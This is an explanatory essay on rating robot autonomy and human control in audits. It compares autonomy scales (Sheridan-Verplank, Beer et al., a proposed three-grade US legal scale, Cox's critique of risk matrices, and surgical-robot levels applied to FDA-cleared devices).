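# Rating robot autonomy and human control in audits

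## What an auditor rates when rating a robot's autonomy

In a robot audit, someone outside the team that built the robot checks the robot and its operator against stated criteria and documents the result. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard or a contract. A regulator can order an audit before a robot goes on sale, a hospital can order one before using the robot, and an insurer can order one before setting a premium. Some manufacturers order audits because their customers want a certificate. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, lists regulators, certifiers, accounting firms and insurers as independent bodies that can give the public grounds for trust, and notes that people sometimes trust systems that are not trustworthy.

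Auditors rate a robot's autonomy because many other requirements depend on it. When a person drives a machine, the driver can watch for hazards such as a child in the corridor or a wet floor, and the auditor can ask about the driver's training. When the machine drives itself, somebody has to show that its sensors and software can cope with these hazards. Rule-makers therefore tend to demand more evidence, testing and supervision as autonomy rises. An operator may skip necessary tests if the rating is too low, or pay to test abilities the robot lacks if it is too high. A rating that is too high may also lead staff to believe the robot has those abilities.

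The shortest way to record a rating is on a coarse scale of about three grades, such as high, medium and low. Anyone can read it at a glance, and a legislator can build it into a rule. But readers can't see what the scale leaves out until they look at what goes into the rating.

### A task, a place and a version

The current edition of ISO 8373, the International Organization for Standardization's robotics vocabulary, defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention" (ISO, 2021). ISO has since sent its members a draft of the next edition, which keeps this definition. The note below the definition is more useful to auditors. In it, ISO (2025) ties the degree of autonomy to "a particular application" and names the quality of the robot's decisions and its independence from people as the two things to evaluate.

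For an auditor, autonomy is the extent to which a robot carries out a given task in a given place without human intervention. Beer, Fisk and Rogers's 2012 technical report, *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, illustrates this with the Roomba, a household robot vacuum cleaner. People call the Roomba autonomous because it vacuums a flat floor by itself. If the task also includes picking up the toys first and emptying the dirt bin afterwards, the Roomba does only part of it. On a staircase, it can do nothing. The same robot should therefore get a different rating in each of these three cases.

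Where a robot works matters as much as what task it does. Beer and colleagues cite an assessment by Carlson, Murphy and Nelson of the failure logs of 15 mobile robots over about three years, in which robots working in the field failed about ten times as often as robots that stayed in research. An auditor who watches a faultless demonstration in the manufacturer's hall therefore learns little about how the robot would perform in a hospital basement. This is why the operating conditions are important, meaning the places, tasks, people and weather for which the robot was designed and assessed.

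The rating also applies to only one version of the software. ISO counts the control system, including its programs, as part of the robot. An update that changes how the robot plans its path therefore changes what the auditor rated, even if the hardware stays the same, and the old rating may no longer hold.

Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers that mention autonomy and found that 238 of them use it only as a label, as in "autonomous robot", with no definition stated or implied. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* separates two senses of autonomy, self-sufficiency (the capability to do a task without outside help) and self-directedness (the capability to choose one's own goals). The Roomba has some self-sufficiency but no self-directedness. Audits of working robots mostly concern self-sufficiency.

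### The vocabulary of control

An auditor also rates how much control people have over the robot. A supervisor is the person whose job is to watch the robot and intervene, either on site or remotely. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements from a distance, as in bomb disposal. In remote assistance, a person only advises the robot from a distance ("go round on the left"), and the robot keeps control of its own movements.

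Engineers describe the supervisor's position relative to a loop that runs from sensing to action and back. With a human in the loop, the robot cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the robot acts and no person can intervene in time. Whether a person can intervene in time depends on how quickly the event unfolds, so a supervisor who sees the robot's video with a three-second delay may be on the loop for a blocked corridor and out of it for a collision one second away.

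An override is any means by which a person can veto, correct, take over or stop a robot's action. A veto blocks an action before it begins, while a takeover gives the person the controls. In what ISO calls semi-autonomous mode, a person's steering may override the program, or the program may override the person, for instance to avoid a collision. An auditor who reads "manual override available" in a manual should therefore check whether the person or the program has priority.

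An emergency stop is a dedicated control, typically a red button, that halts hazardous motion and takes priority over all other commands. A protective stop, in ISO's vocabulary, also halts motion to protect people, but the robot keeps its place in the program so that it can restart easily. Either kind of stop should leave the robot in a safe state, in which it endangers nobody. Cutting the power does not make every robot safe. A cart on a level floor can safely stand still without power, but a two-legged robot falls over.

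### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale of autonomy comes from work on submersibles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how a person and a computer could share control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Nobody could yet build an undersea robot that worked alone, so the practical problem was how to divide the work. The table paraphrases their ten levels as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens presented them in 2000 and Shneiderman reproduces them. The right-hand column shows what each level leaves to the person.

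| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do before the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among the few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follows the suggestion or not |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves | Approves or withholds approval |
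| 6 | Carries out its suggestion after a waiting time | Vetoes within that time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Nothing |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Nothing |
| 9 | Acts, and selects whether to inform the person | Nothing |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Nothing |

The scale is ordinal, so level 6 means more autonomy than level 3, but not necessarily twice as much. Its best feature is that an auditor can test the difference between some neighbouring levels. For example, levels 5 and 6 have similar descriptions, but if the supervisor has fallen asleep, a level 5 robot does nothing while a level 6 robot goes ahead.

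The right-hand column shows the scale's main weakness, which is that it puts separate matters on a single line. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer offers, levels 5 and 6 in whether the person's silence counts as consent, and levels 7 to 9 only in what the person is told afterwards. The scale also has no entry for stopping an action that has already begun, which is what an emergency stop is for. Even the meaning of level 1 depends on the version. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the lowest levels in the 1978 scheme had the person do everything until the computer took over to carry out the decision, whereas in the later wording the computer gives no help at all. An auditor who writes "level 1" should therefore state which version they are using.

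According to Shneiderman, Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. In a later commentary, quoted in EE World's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Sheridan argued that a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective". He was discussing system design, whereas an auditor has the easier job of describing a division of work that somebody else has already made. But that description needs more than one number. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already split automation into four stages in 2000 (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and allowed each stage its own level.

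### Who senses, who plans and who acts

Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) applied the idea to robots in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*. Their 2012 report presents the method as a series of questions: what task the robot is to perform, what aspects of the task it should perform, and to what extent it can perform them. For the second and third questions, they divide every task into sensing, planning and acting, and ask whether the person, the robot or both do each part. They then place the robot on their own ten-level scale, and finally consider how that level affects the people around it, including their trust and workload.

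In one example, a person drives a robot from a distance, and the robot helps to avoid obstacles by sensing them and adjusting its movement. The person still does nearly all the planning. In another, the person names a destination and the robot does the rest, including most of the planning.

One example is a hospital delivery robot, a cabinet on wheels that carries medicines and linen from the stores to the wards. Staff load it and tell it where to go, and it plans its own route and drives there. When it gets stuck, for instance behind a parked bed, somebody has to come and free it. The interview study *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* uses delivery robots to illustrate this pattern of work, in which people give the robot orders at intervals and it works without their oversight in between. Applying Beer and colleagues' questions to four of the robot's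 functions gives the following results.

| Function | Who senses | Who plans | Who acts | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading the cabinet | Staff | Staff | Staff | None |
| Travelling to the ward | Robot | Robot, once staff have named the ward | Robot | High |
| Avoiding people and trolleys | Robot | Robot | Robot | High |
| Getting free when stuck | Robot detects that it has stopped; staff find out why | Staff | Staff | Low |

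No single word accurately summarizes the last column. "High" would describe the robot in the corridor but mislead the ward manager who has to find staff for the loading, and "medium" would not describe any of the four functions. A full rating would cover more functions than these four.

Even a numerical autonomy rating depends on what the auditor counts. Beer and colleagues describe a measure from Yanco and Drury that divides task time into the percentage when the robot works on its own and the percentage when a person has to control it. Suppose a delivery takes 20 minutes, including two that staff spend loading and unloading. If that handling counts as human control, the robot's autonomy is 18/20, or 90 percent. Beer and colleagues also suggest counting subtasks instead of minutes. If the job consists of loading, driving and unloading, the robot completes one subtask of three, or 33 percent.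 Both figures are correct, though the first looks "high" and the second "low". The time measure can also give a slower robot a higher score. If the drive takes 38 minutes and handling still takes two, the robot scores 38/40, or 95 percent. Beer and colleagues warn that robot speed, the user's response time and misplaced trust can all distort measures based on time.

Kim and colleagues object to making the human and robot shares add up to 100, because more work by the person then has to mean less by the robot. They compare a teleoperated robot with a swarm of drones. Both need a good deal of human involvement, but the teleoperated robot would stand idle without its operator, while the drones do a great deal themselves. Kim and colleagues therefore treat human and robot involvement as independent quantities.

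Researchers who study medical and care robots have also moved towards rating autonomy by function. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a systematic review of robots that help people through social contact, examines the level of autonomy for each function instead of each robot. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, recommends reporting four dimensions so that a single label doesn't hide differences between them: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend; how far the work can proceed without continuous input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions, overrides the system and answers for it. The same review still sorts autonomy into four classes from low to high, which suggests that single labels are hard to give up.

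None of these ratings measures danger. Beer and colleagues note that a navigation mistake is usually far less serious than a mistake about which medicine a patient should take. The delivery robot has high autonomy in choosing corridors, where a wrong turn wastes a few minutes, but none in choosing what goes into the cabinet, where an error could injure someone. For that choice, the auditor has to look at the staff.

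### How much the robot decides, and how well people can intervene

Shneiderman puts automation and human control on separate axes, rejecting the assumption that more automation means less human control. A modern camera, for example, does much of its work automatically and still leaves the photographer in charge. An airbag is also highly automated but leaves no time for anyone to intervene, and Shneiderman concludes that such devices need extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. Both axes are labeled only from low to high, so an auditor who adopts them still has to decide what to measure.

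His example of automation gone wrong is MCAS, the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers believed it could not fail. The manual did not mention it, and the pilots had no training in switching to manual override. An auditor who asked only how much the software decided would have overlooked the gaps in the manual and the training.

People's sense of their own role matters here too. Beer and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which a robot helped people assemble Lego. People who saw the robot as more autonomous blamed themselves less for errors. The stakes were low in that task, but a porter who thinks the delivery robot looks after itself may be slow to feel that stopping it is his job.

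Suppose two hospitals buy the same delivery robot with the same software and run it in similar corridors. In the first, the staff know where the stop button is, and a supervisor answers the robot's call for help within a minute. In the second, the robot runs at night, the button faces the wall when the robot is parked, and calls to the phone number on its side ring in an empty office. The robot decides as much in both places, so it gets the same grade on any scale of autonomy, even though people can intervene more easily in the first. The auditor can find out how much the robot decides by reading the logs and listing the actions it took without asking anyone, but has to go to the ward at night, press the button and ring the number to find out how well people can intervene.

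## A three-level scale proposed for US law

US legislators who want to regulate robots by their autonomy can copy definitions from the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (July 2026). The foundation is a think tank, and its robotics project, according to Hyperdimensional's *A Cascade of Conscientiousness*, aims among other things to create a favourable legal climate for deploying autonomous machines at scale. The definitions sort control systems into non-autonomous, low-autonomy and high-autonomy. This scale is as coarse as high, medium and low, but the foundation defines its terms much more carefully than most people define those labels.

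The foundation objects that American rules describe robots by their physical form. One example is the Humanoid ROBOT Act, a Senate bill of November 2025 that would stop federal agencies and their contractors from buying robots developed by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to FedScoop's *House lawmakers lay groundwork to create robotics commission*. The Federal Communications Commission has also restricted imports of advanced foreign robots, which NDTV Profit's *How Trump's Ban On Cheap Chinese Humanoids May Stunt US Robotics* describes by form, as humanoids, quadrupeds and wheeled robots.

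In *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is*, the post that accompanies the classification, Alden and Michael (2026) warn that a vague definition can cover robot vacuum cleaners when the target is warehouse robots. Such a definition can also exempt a robot with the same vulnerabilities as a humanoid because it rolls instead of walking. Alden and Michael expect new kinds of robot bodies to appear as autonomy improves, soon making bills written around today's bodies obsolete.

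The foundation proposes that drafters combine a definition of the hardware, such as "articulated robot", with a definition of the control system, such as "high-autonomy". This is easier when the categories are few and simple. The foundation rejects several common terms as too broad or too specific, including "service robot", which in ISO's vocabulary covers any robot that does useful tasks for people or equipment. Its three grades of autonomy follow from its view of how control software works, and it does not argue for three grades over four or five.

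### Motions, actions and tasks

The foundation defines a motion as a single physical movement, such as changing the angle of a gripper. An action is a sequence of motions that accomplishes something. For example, picking up an item combines reaching, closing the gripper and lifting. A task is a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, such as stocking a shelf, which involves opening a box, picking out the items, carrying them and putting them down.

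Control has three corresponding layers. Action planning breaks a task down into actions, which includes deciding which objects the robot handles and in what order. Motion planning breaks each action down into motions, and motion control carries them out. An auditor applying the test identifies who or what performs each layer.

| Grade | Motion control | Motion planning | Action planning | The foundation's examples |
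|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-autonomous | Software | Person | Person | Scripted robots, teleoperated robots |
| Low-autonomy | Software | Software | Person, or a system that selects among sequences written in advance | Picking and placing with machine vision; warehouse robots that steer around obstacles |
| High-autonomy | Software | Software | Software | A robot told to "load the dishwasher" that works out which items to pick up and where they go |

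The first two grades, motion control and motion planning, differ in what the sensors affect. If a polishing robot presses harder when its force sensor gives a low reading, the sensor affects only how well the robot performs a motion that somebody else chose, so this is motion control. If the robot detects a misplaced clamp and goes around it, the sensor has changed which motions the robot performs, so this is motion planning.

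The person who does the planning need not be near the robot. A welding robot that works all night in an empty hall is still non-autonomous if a programmer determined its every motion, even if that programmer has since left the company. Many people would expect the opposite answer under ISO's definition, which is based on performing tasks without human intervention.

The foundation ties autonomy to the software, so a robot arm's grade can change when its software does. It therefore gives drafters three ways to word a bill, which can cover a robot that operates under a high-autonomy control system, a robot capable of running one, or the software alone. The second wording would cover an arm that runs a fixed script but has a computer powerful enough for an action-planning model, but the first would not. An audit based on the second wording would therefore include robots that would become high-autonomy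 only after an update they may never receive.

### Four robots in two orders

The first of four example robots is an arm in a fenced cell that uses a camera to find parts in a tray and moves them to a conveyor belt. The second is a fleet of wheeled robots that carries shelves around a warehouse at night with nobody on site or watching remotely. The third is a home robot that clears the table and loads the dishwasher. It works out its own actions, but shows each one on a tablet and waits for somebody in the household to approve it. The fourth is the same home robot with the approval step switched off.

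The planning test puts the arm and the fleet in the low-autonomy grade and both home robots in the high-autonomy grade. An auditor could also order them by how long each normally runs before it needs a person. The times in the table are invented but realistic.

| Robot | Who plans the actions | Grade by planning | Usual run without a person | Order by running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse fleet | Engineers, in advance; dispatch software selects | Low-autonomy | 12 hours | 1 |
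| Arm in a fenced cell | Engineers, in advance | Low-autonomy | 2 hours, until the tray is empty | 2 |
| Home robot without approval | The robot | High-autonomy | 1 hour, until it needs a new task | 3 |
| Home robot with approval | The robot | High-autonomy | 20 seconds, until the next action | 4 |

Of the six pairs the four robots form, two get equal grades on the planning test. In each of the other four, the robot with the higher grade needs a person sooner. Different times would change some of these results. If the fourth robot tidied the whole house while the family was at work, it would go longer than the arm without needing a person. The robot that waits for approval would still need a person soonest, because it cannot complete more than one action alone.

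The difference could matter a good deal in a statute. Suppose a law required a remote supervisor only for high-autonomy robots. The household that already approves every movement of a plate would have to pay for a supervisor, while the warehouse fleet could keep running with nobody to notice a collision at night.

The two home robots show a second problem. One must wait for a person's approval before it picks up a full kettle, while the other has already lifted the kettle by the time anyone objects. They get the same grade because the test doesn't cover approval, veto or stopping. The first robot's software makes it wait, so the control systems do differ, though the foundation might reply that approval is part of how a family uses the robot.

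An older analysis for the US Air Force separates the two matters. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, compares automation with a subordinate who books travel. A subordinate who can act on "Get me to LAX on Monday" has more autonomy than one who needs to hear which website to use and whether to rent a car. Miller calls this the level of abstraction. But a subordinate who hands over finished tickets also has more autonomy than one who must ask before each booking, and this is the level of authority. (Miller adds a third dimension, the resources the subordinate may use.)

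Miller divides authority into seven relationships, ranging from full authority, where the subordinate need not report, to none. They include "override", where the subordinate proceeds unless the supervisor steps in, and "approval", where it cannot proceed until the supervisor agrees. The planning test measures only how abstract an order a robot can take. Both home robots can take an order as abstract as "load the dishwasher", but the first has approval authority, and the second has override authority or more, depending on whether anyone can interrupt it. Because the foundation designed its definitions to be combined, a drafter could add a clause on authority without changing the three grades.

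### Level and scope

In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) make a related distinction between the level of autonomy and its scope, which is how much the autonomous functions cover. A vacuum cleaner that can cross a room, avoid obstacles and schedule its cleaning so as not to disturb the owner has greater scope than one that can only cross a room and avoid obstacles, even if both work without help.

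Fisher and colleagues rate the level on a list of seven grades, most of them defined by what the operator has to do. Under partial autonomy, the operator must keep watching and be ready to step in immediately. Under conditional autonomy, the operator can look away but must respond to a request. Under high autonomy, the operator can safely leave the system alone within certain limits, such as a particular area. The warehouse fleet seems to fit the high autonomy grade, so "high autonomy" on this list and "low-autonomy" on the foundation's scale can both correctly describe the same robots.

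Even the list of seven grades partly mixes level with scope. Its second-lowest grade, "low autonomy", covers straightforward tasks that the machine does entirely by itself, with nobody ready to take over. Yet it ranks below grades in which an operator must watch all the time. Only the simplicity of the tasks can explain the low ranking, and simplicity is closer to scope than to level.

Fisher and colleagues also point out that widening a system's scope can lower its level, because the wider scope may include tasks the system cannot manage alone. Designers often restrict the scope so that the system can run at a high level. This helps explain why the two rankings of the four robots were nearly the reverse of each other. The fleet can run unattended because engineers have limited it to moving shelves on a flat floor, while the home robot needs approval because a kitchen contains kettles, knives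 and fragile china. Robots that people watch closely will therefore often get the top grade on a scale that rewards broad planning.

### What three grades lose

Some of these problems would remain if the foundation had based its grades on authority or running time instead of planning. In a 2018 commentary, whose abstract appears in ScienceGate's *continuous analog* listing, Miller argued that relationships between people and automation vary continuously along many dimensions, while any scheme of levels groups them and treats all those within a level as alike.

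Miller's counterexample is an ordinary e-mail filter. Giving the whole filter one level misrepresents what it does and how its user deals with it, and so does giving one level to each stage of information processing within its components. A typical filter deletes some messages without telling anyone, moves others to a folder where the user may find them, and leaves doubtful ones in the inbox with a warning. A home robot could also vary by task, needing approval to handle knives but not spoons.

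Miller accepts that levels can be highly productive when they strip away detail that obscures an underlying explanation. But he argues that nobody yet knows enough about human-automation interaction to tell which details to leave out, so better models have to come before a good set of levels.

The amount of detail lost depends on how many robots fall into each grade. Suppose an inspector grades 100 robots and finds 80 low, 15 medium and 5 high. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 3,275, or about two-thirds, contain two robots with the same grade, so the inspector can't tell from the grades which of the two needs attention first. The top grade can also become crowded over time. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, gives the example of the EU's energy labels, which ran from A to G until appliances improved so much that regulators added A+, A++ and A+++, and then had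 to rearrange the whole scale. The foundation's top grade has no upper limit, so it already includes a robot that loads a dishwasher and would also include any later robot that runs an entire household.

Near a boundary between levels, a small difference can change a system's rating. A low-autonomy system chooses among action sequences that somebody specified in advance, and a high-autonomy system generates new ones. A kitchen robot with 500 stored sequences for clearing a table would have low autonomy. If an update let it combine the same actions in an order that nobody had specified, it would move up a level, although the family would see no change on most evenings. Manufacturers have a reason to care about such boundaries. Krisper notes that in the car industry's method for grading hazards, lowering one borderline score can reduce the required safety level from D to C, which halves the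 development effort.

Averaging the grades of several robots at one site does not work, because the grades are ordinal. Suppose site A has two low-autonomy robots, and site B has one non-autonomous and one high-autonomy robot. If non-autonomous, low and high autonomy count as 1, 2 and 3, both sites average 2. If they count as 1, 2 and 4, site A averages 2 and site B 2.5. If they count as 1, 3 and 4, site A averages 3 and site B 2.5. All three numberings keep the grades in order, and the scale gives no reason to choose one over another.

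Multiplying grades is no better, though organisations do it. Wolters Kluwer cites a table in British aviation guidance that uses numbers only as labels for words. Multiplying them makes a remote but hazardous event appear twice as risky as an improbable but major one.

The wording of grades can also be ambiguous. Krisper gives another example from the car industry, where one grade covers situations that occur "a few times per year" and the next those that occur "once a month or more often". A rater has to guess which grade fits a situation that occurs eight times a year. If a scale offers only "high", "medium" and "low" with no definitions, each auditor has to define the grades, and one may think of planning while another thinks of supervision. The foundation's scale is much less ambiguous. Two auditors with access to the software should usually agree on who plans the actions, even if they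 disagree about whether a sequence counts as specified in advance.

### Cox on risk matrices

Safety engineers have had a similar dispute over the risk matrix, a grid that grades hazards by likelihood and severity, using labels such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, compared these grades with the quantity they are supposed to represent. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 percent. This problem, which he called poor resolution, accompanies range compression, in which very different risks receive the same grade.

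A matrix can also put hazards in the wrong order. Krisper retells an example from Cox and colleagues in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the first arguably rates medium and the second high. But the first machine leaks 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

Cox then asked what conditions a matrix must meet for its grades to make sense at all. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proofs. In them, probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and risk is their product. The weakest reasonable requirement, which Cox calls weak consistency, is that every hazard in the top grade has a higher risk than every hazard in the bottom grade.

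This already rules out many matrices. Hazards of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, probability × severity = n, while the borders between cells are horizontal or vertical. If a high cell shared an edge with a low cell, the curve through the middle of that edge would pass through both. Some points in the low cell would lie above the curve and some in the high cell below it, so some low hazards would be riskier than some high ones. High and low cells therefore cannot share an edge, and a weakly consistent matrix needs at least three grades.

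Cox also requires that a small increase in probability and severity not move a hazard straight from the lowest grade to the highest (betweenness), and that hazards of equal risk get equal grades, at least at the extremes (consistent colouring). Only one arrangement of a three-by-three matrix with three grades meets all of Cox's requirements. The left column and bottom row are low, the top right cell is high, and the other three cells are medium.

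Even this arrangement ranks some hazards in the wrong order. If both axes are divided into equal thirds, a hazard with a probability of 0.30 and a severity of 0.95 falls in the bottom row and counts as low, with a risk of 0.285. A hazard with 0.35 on both axes falls in the middle cell and counts as medium, but its risk is only about 0.12.

A risk matrix gives its worst results when severe hazards are rare and mild ones common. Cox's example has two grades on each axis, divided at 0.5, and sets frequency at 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.6 then has frequency 0.15 and a risk of 0.09, but it is rated medium because its severity is above the cut. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35 and a higher risk of 0.14, but it is rated low. Apart from ties at the cut, every medium hazard in this example is less risky than every low one, so tossing a coin would be a more accurate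 way to pick the riskier of the two than using the matrix.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's argument on data about 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as the argument requires. The "low" grade contained risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. Yet the matrix kept its grades in the right order for the real infections, and the order went wrong only after they added four artificial data points to fill a gap. They concluded that Cox was right in theory but that the problem had limited practical scope in their data.

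Not all of this applies to robots. Cox could show that a grade was wrong because he had a formula for the true risk, and nobody has one for autonomy. Poor resolution and range compression do apply, since they arise whenever many different things share a few labels. The errors of order matter if an auditor rates level and scope separately and then combines them into one grade. Designers often narrow the scope to raise the level, so the two will tend to be negatively correlated, which is the condition under which Cox's matrices performed worst.

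### When a coarse grade is good enough

Many people who use risk matrices know most of these objections and still find the matrices useful. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends them as a way to get timely results from a workshop and focus decision-makers on the highest priorities, and thinks the discussion they provoke is sometimes more useful than the rating. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues need treatment first and which need no further attention for now. Vatanpour and colleagues would also keep it, as long as its output informs decisions rather than replacing them.

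The same defence applies to the foundation's scale. A hospital group with 60 robots and two auditors has to start somewhere, and the auditors can probably tell who plans the actions from the technical documentation, without visiting every site. Mistakes matter less when the grade decides only the order of visits, because the auditors will learn more on site. But triage needs a grade that reflects the danger. Auditors who worried about unattended machines and started with the high-autonomy robots would reach the warehouse fleet last.

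There is also a sound argument against adding more grades. Krisper accepts that people find a scale with few levels easier to judge, and Eight to Late mentions Cox's discussion of "spurious risk resolution", which is apparent detail that has no basis. An auditor who gives a rating of 7 out of 10 implies that they can tell a 7 from a 6, and perhaps that the difference matters to the people supervising the robot. However, Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether levels predict human performance.

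Figures can mislead in the same way. Suppose an auditor watches a delivery robot that calls for help in three of 200 deliveries. The report could state that the robot is 98.5 percent autonomous. But with only three calls, the true rate of calls could plausibly be anything from about 0.3 to 4.3 percent, even if every delivery was typical. The sample is too small to justify the decimal place in "98.5", and "high" would better reflect the evidence for this robot.

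Krisper proposes recording real quantities with their uncertainty instead of grades, whether coarse or fine. For the delivery robot, an auditor could record that it called for help three times in 200 deliveries over two days, each time in the corridor by the kitchen. Anyone who needs a grade for triage can derive one from that record, but can't work out from a grade of "high" how often the robot called or where it got stuck.

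## Surgical robots rated from level 0 to level 5

With most surgical robots, the surgeon sits at a console a few metres from the patient and moves controls that the robot's instruments follow. A few robots cut or drill by themselves once a surgeon has approved a plan. *Medical robotics*, a 2017 editorial in *Science Robotics* by Yang, Cambias and colleagues, proposed six levels of autonomy to cover this range. Levels for cars already existed, and Yang and colleagues offered theirs as "one possible framework" for medical robots, to start a discussion.

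| Level | What the robot does | Surgical example | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Copies the surgeon's movements | Teleoperated instruments that scale down hand movements | Controls every movement |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or steadies the surgeon's movements | A virtual boundary that keeps the tool inside a permitted region | Controls the tool continuously |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a specific task | Sewing a row of stitches where the surgeon has indicated | Starts the task, watches, and intervenes as needed |
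| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes how to do a task, then does it | Milling bone to a plan that software drew up | Selects or approves the plan |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under supervision | Operating as a trainee surgeon would | Supervises, as a senior surgeon supervises a trainee |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs the entire operation | A "robotic surgeon", which in 2017 was science fiction | Nothing |

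Yang and colleagues did not name a surgical device for level 3, so the table uses a type of robot that hospitals already have. Their example was a powered artificial leg that senses when the wearer wants to move and adjusts without the wearer's attention. The leg fits the definition poorly because the wearer does not select or approve anything.

Levels 1 and 2 are easier to tell apart. At level 1 the surgeon's control is continuous, so the tool should stop when the surgeon's hand stops. At level 2 the surgeon only starts the task and the robot carries it out. Level 3 depends on who draws up the plan, level 4 on who makes the medical decisions, and level 5 partly on how many kinds of operation the robot can do. A robot that removed gallbladders without any help but could do nothing else would be hard to place, because the scale, like Fisher and colleagues' list of seven grades, mixes level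 of autonomy with range of tasks.

### Rating 49 robots from public documents

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, applied a version of these levels to robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023. They downloaded the records of two FDA databases and searched a third for robots used in surgery. After removing duplicates, they screened 37,981 records and read 6,445 documents. They matched 1,620 of these documents to 49 robots, counting successive generations of a company's robot as one.

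The documents were summaries and statements from companies' FDA submissions and pages from a device database. Lee and colleagues also read manufacturers' and distributors' websites, which are a risky basis for a rating because companies use them to advertise. Companies marketed three of the robots as having artificial intelligence or machine learning that the FDA summaries did not mention. One was the ARTAS iX, a hair-transplant robot that Lee and colleagues rated level 3.

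One researcher, Lee, screened the records and identified the robots. Lee and colleagues don't describe a second rater for the levels or a procedure for settling disagreements. High agreement between two raters could also be misleading, because Lee and colleagues put 86 percent of the robots at level 1. Two raters who assigned levels at random in the published proportions would still agree on about 75 percent of the robots.

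The published counts also show how often the scale gives two robots the same level. A group of n robots contains n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs.

| Level | Robots | Pairs with the same level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 42 × 41 / 2 = 861 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 × 2 / 2 = 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 49 | 870 |

The 49 robots form 49 × 48 / 2 = 1,176 pairs, of which 870, or 74 percent, are ties. The six-level scale therefore separates these robots less well than the three grades separated the inspector's 100 imaginary robots, where about two-thirds of the pairs were ties. This is mostly because so many of the 49 robots are at level 1. If they were spread as evenly as possible over the same three levels, only 376 pairs, or 32 percent, would be ties.

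Level 1 is crowded partly because the definitions changed. Lee and colleagues reserve level 0 for surgery without a robot, so teleoperated robots, which Yang and colleagues put at level 0, move up to level 1. That level also includes robots that push back against the surgeon's hand. Lee and colleagues distinguish the two kinds in their definition of level 1, as "passive support" and "active guidance", but combine them in their counts. If the 42 robots at level 1 were split evenly between the two kinds, counting them separately would reduce the number of tied pairs from 870 to 429, or 36 percent of all pairs.

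Robots' levels have also changed little over time. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2017 that some devices had already reached level 3. Lee and colleagues found no robot above level 3 at the end of 2023, and the newest of their three level 3 robots dated from 2015.

### When one function decides the level

Lee and colleagues rate each robot by its highest capability, so a single automated function can raise a robot's level. They place Senhance, a robot for abdominal surgery, at level 2 and the similar da Vinci, the market leader, at level 1. Surgeons operate the instruments of both robots from a console. Of Senhance's listed features, automated camera control best fits level 2. With that feature switched off, Senhance would be much the same robot, but the case for rating it level 2 would be weaker.

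AquaBeam, also at level 2, removes prostate tissue with a water jet after the surgeon has completed a treatment map from ultrasound and camera images. A misdirected jet may remove tissue permanently, whereas a wrong movement of Senhance's camera only interrupts the surgeon's view for a moment. Lee and colleagues accept that levels do not fully classify risk, which depends on the procedure.

Another level 2 device, the TMINI, is a handheld tool for knee surgery that automatically compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand. Yet Lee and colleagues give hand tremor filtering as an example of level 1, so a second rater could reasonably have put the TMINI there.

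At the higher levels, published ratings conflict. Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One at level 3. Its software drafts a plan for a hip or knee operation, and the robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) puts robotic bone milling at level 4, along with laser eye surgery. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026) repeats the finding that 6 percent of cleared robots are at level 3, but describes them as able to suture. The three robots at that level mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles, and none of them sutures. Yang and colleagues used suturing as their example of level 2.

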